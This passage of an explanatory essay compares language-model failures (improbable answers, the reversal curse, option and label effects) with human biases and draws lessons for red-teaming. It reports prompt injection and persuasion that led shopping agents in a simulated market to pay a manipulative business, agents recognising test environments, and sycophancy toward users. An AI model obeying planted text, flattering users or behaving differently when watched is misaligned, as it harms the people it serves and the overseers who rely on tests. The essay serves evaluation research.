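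The gap between people and models has largely closed on text questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on the benchmark. Its developers once said that people beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed out that claim.

### When the right answer is improbable

McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that training on next-word prediction should make a model more likely to err when the task is rare, the input is unusual, or the correct answer is improbable.

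They explain the effect of a rare answer with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well an answer fits the question, and P(output) measures how common the answer is. When a model counts letters, only one number fits, so it shouldn't matter how common that number is. But a model that has learned to count imperfectly will assign a plausible fit to several numbers, and the most common of them will have an advantage.

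GPT-4 made exactly this kind of mistake. It correctly counted 30 letters in one string, then gave 30 again for a string of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. To see how this could cause the mistake, suppose that the correct number gets 0.5 for fit and its neighbour gets 0.4, and that 30 is three times as common as 29. (These figures are invented.)

| Letters in the string | Score for 29 | Score for 30 | Answer |
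|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 30, correct |
| 29 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 30, wrong |

The model counts equally well in both rows, but imperfectly. Because 30 is a common number, the model favors it as an answer, which makes it more likely to be right in the row where 30 is correct and wrong in the other.

Rare tasks caused similar trouble. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32 to get 622.4. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6 rather than 490.2. The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears widely on the web.

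The next table shows how often GPT-4 was right in 2023. Pig Latin is a children's game that rearranges the letters of each word.

| What varied | Task | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into a version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Writing a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues had also predicted that an unusual input would cause less difficulty than an unusual answer. The model is less likely to produce an unusual answer whenever it is unsure, but an unusual input is a problem only if the task requires experience with that particular text.

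A person who can decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places can usually decode one that shifts each letter by 12. Language models were much better at decoding the 13-place cipher, because people often use it online to hide spoilers and rarely use the 12-place one.

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a newer reasoning model, an early version of o1. It did far better on rare tasks than earlier models had. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, but it used many more tokens on the rare version. The difference in accuracy returned when the researchers made a sorting task harder by having every word begin with the same letter; o1 then sorted words into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order.

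Reasoning training had reduced errors, but models still made more of them when the correct answer was improbable. o1's accuracy at decoding a cipher ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the models of late 2026. Humanity's First Exam includes 32 prompts that require manipulating symbols strictly by rule, but its variations don't change how probable the answer is. Models that can write and run a short program can avoid the problem, since a program counts to 29 as accurately as to 30.

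### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found another failure that the order of words in training helps explain. They trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. In one set, the name always came before the description. When a prompt gave the description first, models trained on this set were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

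Models can also fail to reverse facts about real people. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of models that can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. We might therefore have expected from human psychology that the reversed question would be harder, but not that learning the fact would give no help at all. A simple explanation is that the model learns by predicting the next word, so a sentence that begins with Barrington's name trains it to produce the film's title after her name, but not to produce her name after the title.

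Researchers developed this explanation after seeing the failure, but it has since passed some tests. It implies that models with a different training objective should do better, and *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. It also implies that training on facts in both orders should help, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that doing so made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. The same experiments showed that the models understood inverse relations, such as parent and child, so a lack of understanding can't explain the failure.

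Word order may not be the only cause of reversal failures. Diffusion language models learn to restore missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this weakens the asymmetry but that some failures remain.

More training data alone hasn't solved the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of tokens aren't enough, because most facts appear rarely and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that a model with 1 billion parameters still almost always failed on reversed facts after ordinary training. Changing the training data raised its success rate to 50%.

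The failure persists in 2026, at least in small models. The largest models have probably been trained on most well-known facts in both orders, and many can search the web, so their users may rarely notice the failure.

Testers also need to choose their questions carefully. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid conclusion. Every poodle is a dog, but a model is right if it doesn't conclude that every dog is a poodle.

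### The order and format of options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also influence a model's answer, as it did with GPT-3 in Itzhak and colleagues' 2023 tests. In Ge and colleagues' 2026 study, option order still influenced the answers of conversational models but hardly affected those of reasoning models.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with people on a survey question about how much attention they pay to politics. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered the share choosing a particular answer by 4.4 percentage points among people and 10.6 points in a Mistral model, but changed it by half a point or less in the OpenAI and Qwen models and a system called Scout. On another set of questions, people gave the same answer to different phrasings about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for Scout and 100% for the other eight models.

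Option order therefore affects people's answers too, but the effect is stronger in some models than in people and barely present in others. Someone who knew the research on surveys would have thought to test models for it.

The effect of labels is a better example of how models differ from people. Theories of moral judgement don't explain why the labels in tests by Oh and Demberg (2025) and Huang (2026) changed models' answers. McCoy and colleagues expected something like this in 2023, because a system that learns the probabilities of word sequences should react to the exact sequence it receives. But that reasoning doesn't show which labels will change a model's answers, or in which direction.

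### Which theory predicts the failures better

| Failure | What human psychology suggests | What next-word prediction suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting or misplacing things in a picture | Few errors on such simple scenes | Nothing specific |
| Missing an improbable answer | Slower work and some slips | More errors, as McCoy and colleagues predicted |
| Failing a rare version of a familiar task | Some difficulty, but a known rule should carry over | More errors, as McCoy and colleagues predicted |
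| Knowing a fact in only one direction | Weaker recall in the other direction | Little or no recall, explained after the discovery |
| Changing an answer with the order of options | A modest effect | Some effect, of unknown size and direction |
| Changing an answer with the labels | Little or no effect | Some effect, of unknown size and direction |

For failures with text, the training objective is clearly a better basis for prediction than human psychology. Researchers used it to predict that the probability effects would exist and in which direction, and it helped them work out when the failure on reversed facts would disappear. But it is no better than human psychology for predicting the size of a failure. No one could have used Bayes' rule to predict that GPT-4 would reverse 53% of improbable word lists correctly instead of 80%.

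Neither theory would have led a tester to the visual errors, which make up most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. McCoy and colleagues' account covers how models learn from text and leaves out training on images, so it explains little about what models get from a picture. Since extra reasoning helps so little, the mistake may happen before the reasoning starts, when the model turns the picture into something it can reason about. That suggests looking at how developers train models on images.

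Some failures from earlier tests could also belong on this list, such as switching to an answer that the prompt merely repeats and preferring the word "no".

### People make some of these mistakes too

A critic could reply that these failures are more human than they look. People respond to the order of options, read common words faster than rare ones and miss easy questions when their attention slips. In *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), people's wrong answers were often identical or very similar to the models', even on questions that weren't designed to trick them.

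*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) goes further and argues that people and models answer everyday reasoning questions by the same mechanism, matching familiar patterns. One question is where Chicago is in relation to Ali, who was facing the city and has turned right. The researchers later retested people on the questions they had got wrong. Their answers were moderately consistent, so at least some of the mistakes were more than lapses of attention.

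This reply works well for option order and reasonably well for the effect of rare material. But it mostly shows that an effect exists in both people and models, which is the weakest kind of match. A person who is slightly worse at recalling a fact backwards is not much like a model that can't do it at all. The reply is also too easy to make if any human example counts, because some person has probably made almost every mistake a model makes.

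A stricter approach is to give models problems on which people make a well-known mistake and check whether the models' wrong answers match it. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models this way and found that most of their errors were unlike human biases. The models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. The problems came from research on human bias, where human-like errors should be easiest to find, so this is fairly strong evidence about those models. It is much weaker evidence about current ones, since all seven are old and may have failed some problems simply through poor reasoning or calculation.

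The result and Malberg and colleagues' finding that most biases in their 20 models ran in the human direction can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model gives 70 correct answers out of 100, makes the typical human mistake 12 times and makes various other mistakes 18 times. If the other mistakes roughly cancel out, its average answer will shift in the human direction, even though a check for only the typical human mistake would miss 18 of its 30 errors.

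## What the findings mean for red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system for failures so that its developers can fix them. Testers need more than a list of human biases, because only some of a model's errors resemble human ones. The list is worth including if it helps testers find failures they would otherwise miss and choose the right fix.

### Turning a human bias into a test

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used four human biases to predict how models that write code would fail. For each bias, they changed ordinary prompts in a way that should cause a particular error. They then checked whether fewer of the resulting programs worked, and whether the faulty ones contained the predicted error. The second check is important because almost any odd change to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy.

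One of the four biases was attribute substitution, the tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked. For example, someone asked how likely a job candidate is to get tenure may instead judge how impressive the candidate's talk was. This human bias led Jones and Steinhardt to an error in OpenAI's Codex that could destroy a user's work. They suspected that Codex would simplify complicated conditions in a similar way, so they asked it for programs that delete only files that use every software package on a list. With one or two packages on the list, Codex wrote a correct program 90% of the time. With three or more, at least 80% of its programs deleted files they should have kept, because they checked for any one of the packages or only for the first.

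In another test, Jones and Steinhardt found a serious failure but gave it a misleading name. They put an unrelated function before the task and called this a test of framing, although it added new material instead of rewording the same facts. The share of Codex's programs that worked fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the last line of the unrelated function. Codex's answer included that line 81% of the time, compared with 4.5% when the line wasn't in the prompt. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that this may happen because neighbouring functions in real code often end in the same way, a cause that has little to do with human judgement.

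Codex is now very old, so the method matters more than the numbers. Jones and Steinhardt also warned that models could fail in ways no familiar system does, and that testers would need methods based on the models themselves as well as comparisons with people.

### The case for psychology and the case against relying on it

Far more people can flatter a chatbot or mention their boss than can write a technical attack. Lennart Meincke told Penn Today that "people may not need to be computer security experts" to get models to misbehave, and persuasion raised compliance in models from three companies. Many users will apply social pressure without meaning any harm, so a weakness to it may also show up in everyday use. Red-teamers can test for this weakness easily because they don't need access to a model's internals.

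The main objection to relying on psychology in red-teaming is that testers would miss too many failures. Research on persuasion and judgement would not have led them to expect that models misread simple pictures or change a moral verdict when the answer labels change. Some human effects are also reversed in models. Making an excessive request first tends to make people more compliant with a smaller one, but it made several models less compliant. A tester who looked only for increased compliance would have recorded no problem.

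Misidentifying the cause of a failure may do more damage than missing the failure, because the developer then believes the problem is solved. For example, removing other people's names from the input would do little to help a model that mostly responds to the repeated answer, as Hu and Qu's models did.

### Persuasion and planted instructions in one market

Most studies test either psychological pressure or technical attacks, which makes the two hard to compare. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tried both on the same agents. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold meals or building work for businesses. One business used its description to manipulate the shopping agents. Three versions of the description used psychological tactics: false credentials (authority), invented popularity (social proof) and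 warnings about competitors (loss aversion). Two others used prompt injection, planting text that an agent may mistake for instructions.

The researchers measured how many payments went to the manipulative business.

| Model | Psychological tactics | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version had some effect in the restaurant market |
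| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | Often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear increase from authority and social proof | Often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Clear increase from authority and social proof | Often captured all payments |

A red team that tested only psychological tactics would have passed Gemini 2.5 Flash and underestimated GPT-4o's vulnerability. The tests would still have been informative, because the three models most susceptible to psychological tactics also failed most completely under prompt injection. With so few models, that overlap may only mean that weaker models fail at more things.

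The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because each tactic had its own wording and nobody matched them for strength. The stronger injection also used the language of an emergency, so it combined a technical trick with psychological pressure. An agent that can't check a restaurant's credentials has some reason to prefer a restaurant that lists them. The fix there is to give the agent a way to verify credentials, because training it to ignore them would also make it ignore real ones.

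Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of purchases, except for one model that rarely managed to buy anything. This distortion was larger than any caused by these tactics. The percentages seem to come from only about 15 purchases per model in each market, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. Bansal and colleagues call it anchoring, but also suggest that agents simply take the first acceptable offer, which is a different cause. If agents never wait, the market could hold back all offers until a deadline. That won't be enough if the first offer distorts how an agent judges later ones, in which case the agent may need to score each offer separately before comparing them.

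The leading models showed hardly any preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so a tester who checked only the search page would have missed this problem and concluded that order didn't matter.

Another label the study takes from human psychology, "paradox of choice", could mislead a developer. Bansal and colleagues use it for their finding that customers did worse when their agents saw more search results. In the restaurant market, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 when agents saw 100 results instead of three. The researchers think the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early, poor offers. Better search and a rule against buying too soon might therefore help more than the shorter list of options a developer might infer from the label.

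### How testers choose what to look for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before and after release, starts from possible harms. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. For cyberattacks, AISI works out dangerous scenarios with security agencies, lists the abilities a model would need, and builds tests for them. Specialists then question the model to find the upper limit of what it can do. For models that might escape human control, AISI borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries, in which an analyst starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

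This approach covers dangers that no list of biases would include, but it can miss what happens in an ordinary conversation. AISI acknowledged in 2025 that its tests of criminal misuse had so far used only single text requests. Such tests can't detect the effect of commitment, which needs an earlier exchange and produced the largest rise in compliance in Meincke and colleagues' study. Psychology can help by suggesting which conversations to place before a dangerous request that testers have already chosen.

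Psychological prompts could also contribute to the first stage of testing. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, described using broad automated tests to find where its experts should look more closely. Psychological prompts suit that role because testers can run them in large numbers and don't have to identify the cause of a failure straight away.

A red team's findings depend heavily on what its members are told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Anthropic's 2022 instructions simply asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into categories. Some exercises allowed half an hour and others two weeks. Two teams could test the same model for the same kind of harm in almost entirely different ways.

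Feffer and colleagues also ran 22,500 automated attacks with different instructions. Changing the area of risk named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under test. These estimates are rough because they rest on three areas of risk and five models. They support the conclusion that designers largely decide what an exercise covers, and that an exercise can't rule out harms it didn't test for. A model that resists all of Cialdini's principles may still fail when a web page contains a planted instruction.

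AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (2026) notes the criticism that red teams find worrying behaviour because they deliberately search for it. A striking example shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or why. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues therefore varied 12 features of a model's situation and estimated how much each one changed the model's behaviour. They also took steps against circular analysis, in which researchers test an idea on the same data that suggested it.

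Shared standards are still being developed. An international network of evaluation bodies met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on best practice, according to AISI.

### A test plan that separates the causes

A tester can often separate possible causes with a few extra controls. Suppose a developer worries that a model gives up correct answers when an expert contradicts it. The tester collects 1,000 questions that the model has answered correctly and asks each one again in four ways:

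1. with a neutral request to check the answer;
2. with a wrong answer that has no speaker;
3. with the same wrong answer from an ordinary person;
4. with the same wrong answer from an expert.

The table shows how often four invented models abandon their correct answers, followed by the averages for the small open models that Hu and Qu tested.

| Model | Neutral request | No speaker | Ordinary person | Expert |
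|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 54% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| Invented model B | 5% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| Invented model C | 5% | 8% | 57% | 60% |
| Invented model D | 5% | 8% | 10% | 60% |
| Hu and Qu's average | 10.3% | 66.5% | 57.4% | 79.4% |

A tester who ran only the expert version would see about 60% for all four invented models and would probably blame deference to experts each time. The other columns point to four different repairs:

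- Model A changes its answers whenever someone asks again. Its developer needs to make the answers more stable, for example by having the model answer several times and keeping the most common answer.
- Model B adopts claims that appear in its input, whoever makes them. The developer could mark outside text as unverified and have the model check each claim before using it.
- Model C follows other people. Passing on their claims without names should remove most of the problem.
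- Model D defers to claimed expertise. The system could verify titles, or remove the ones it can't verify.

Hu and Qu's models mostly resembled model B, with some of model D's weakness. Removing the experts but keeping their claims would lower the rate only from 79.4% to 66.5%. The expert version also introduced a whole panel, so part of its effect may come from that description rather than from expertise.

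The same approach has led to a way to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user instead of offering criticism. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) varied how users expressed a view. Models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic.

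### Checking that a repair has worked

A repair can make a model resist corrections instead of evaluating them carefully. When Hu and Qu's models were shown the right answer after a mistake, they corrected 55.5% of their mistakes if the answer came from ordinary people and 78.4% if it came from experts. They accepted good corrections from experts about as readily as bad ones.

A test that counts only harmful changes can give the same score to a model that has learned to tell good corrections from bad ones and a model that has only learned to ignore both. Suppose a developer reduces harmful changes from 79.4% to 20%. Helpful changes would stay near 70% in the first model but also fall to 20% in the second.

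Testers also need to record effects that contradict their expectations. Ending a question with "right?" seems to invite agreement, but *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that it made models about 7 percentage points less likely to agree on average. In a second round of tests on 91 models, the average hardly changed, but the effect reversed direction in seven models and gained or lost statistical significance in 22. Testers therefore can't conclude much from a near-zero result for one model until someone repeats the test.

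The format of the answers accounted for some of the apparent agreement. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with letters whose meanings they varied, one model's 32-point rise in agreement shrank to 4 points, and another's 16-point rise became an 8-point fall. But 48 of the 49 models whose agreement had clearly fallen still showed a fall.

Repeated trials matter even more for rare failures. If a model fails once in every 100 conversations, the chance that a tester sees no failure in 300 independent conversations is:

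0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 300 conversations pass without a failure, that is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Testers can save effort by running more conversations only where the result is still uncertain. AISI has released a tool that does this, stopping a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

More runs won't help if the model recognises the test. Bose's results showed how much difference the name of a famous experiment can make, so testers should write new scenarios and leave such names out. Agents may still recognise a test because they can explore their surroundings. In an experiment that AISI described in 2026, an agent inferred that it was in a test environment, partly from its knowledge of AISI's work. AISI warns that removing as many clues as possible may not solve the problem. Where developers have records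 of ordinary use, testers can check for differences between those records and behaviour in tests.

### Whole tasks and groups of agents

A model's answers to questions may not show what it will do as an agent. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured how easily agents changed their stated views under persuasion, then gave them coding or web research tasks. The more easily persuaded agents did not reliably show larger changes in how they worked. The study may have been too small to detect a weak link, but testers shouldn't assume that a model that resists persuasion in conversation will also resist it during a task.

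Red-teamers need to follow a task from the first search to the final action and record where it goes wrong. An agent needs a better search if it never finds the opposing evidence, and better judgement if it reads the evidence but ignores it. Bansal and colleagues similarly argue for testing whole markets, because components that work well alone can produce bad results together.

Groups of agents add the problem of false agreement. Hu and Qu point out that several agents may share a model, a prompt or a source, so their agreement can be one piece of evidence repeated several times. Suppose five agents each give a wrong answer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of the five will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five rely on one web page that is wrong 20% of the time, they will all give the same wrong answer 20% of the time, and their unanimity will make it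 look convincing.

A tester can check for this by varying the number of agents and the number of sources separately. One group of five agents might read five independent reports, while another reads five copies of a single report. Another agent then sees each group's answers and their sources, and makes the final decision. If it gives both groups' answers equal weight, adding more agents won't make the system safer, and the developer should have the deciding agent count independent sources instead of votes.
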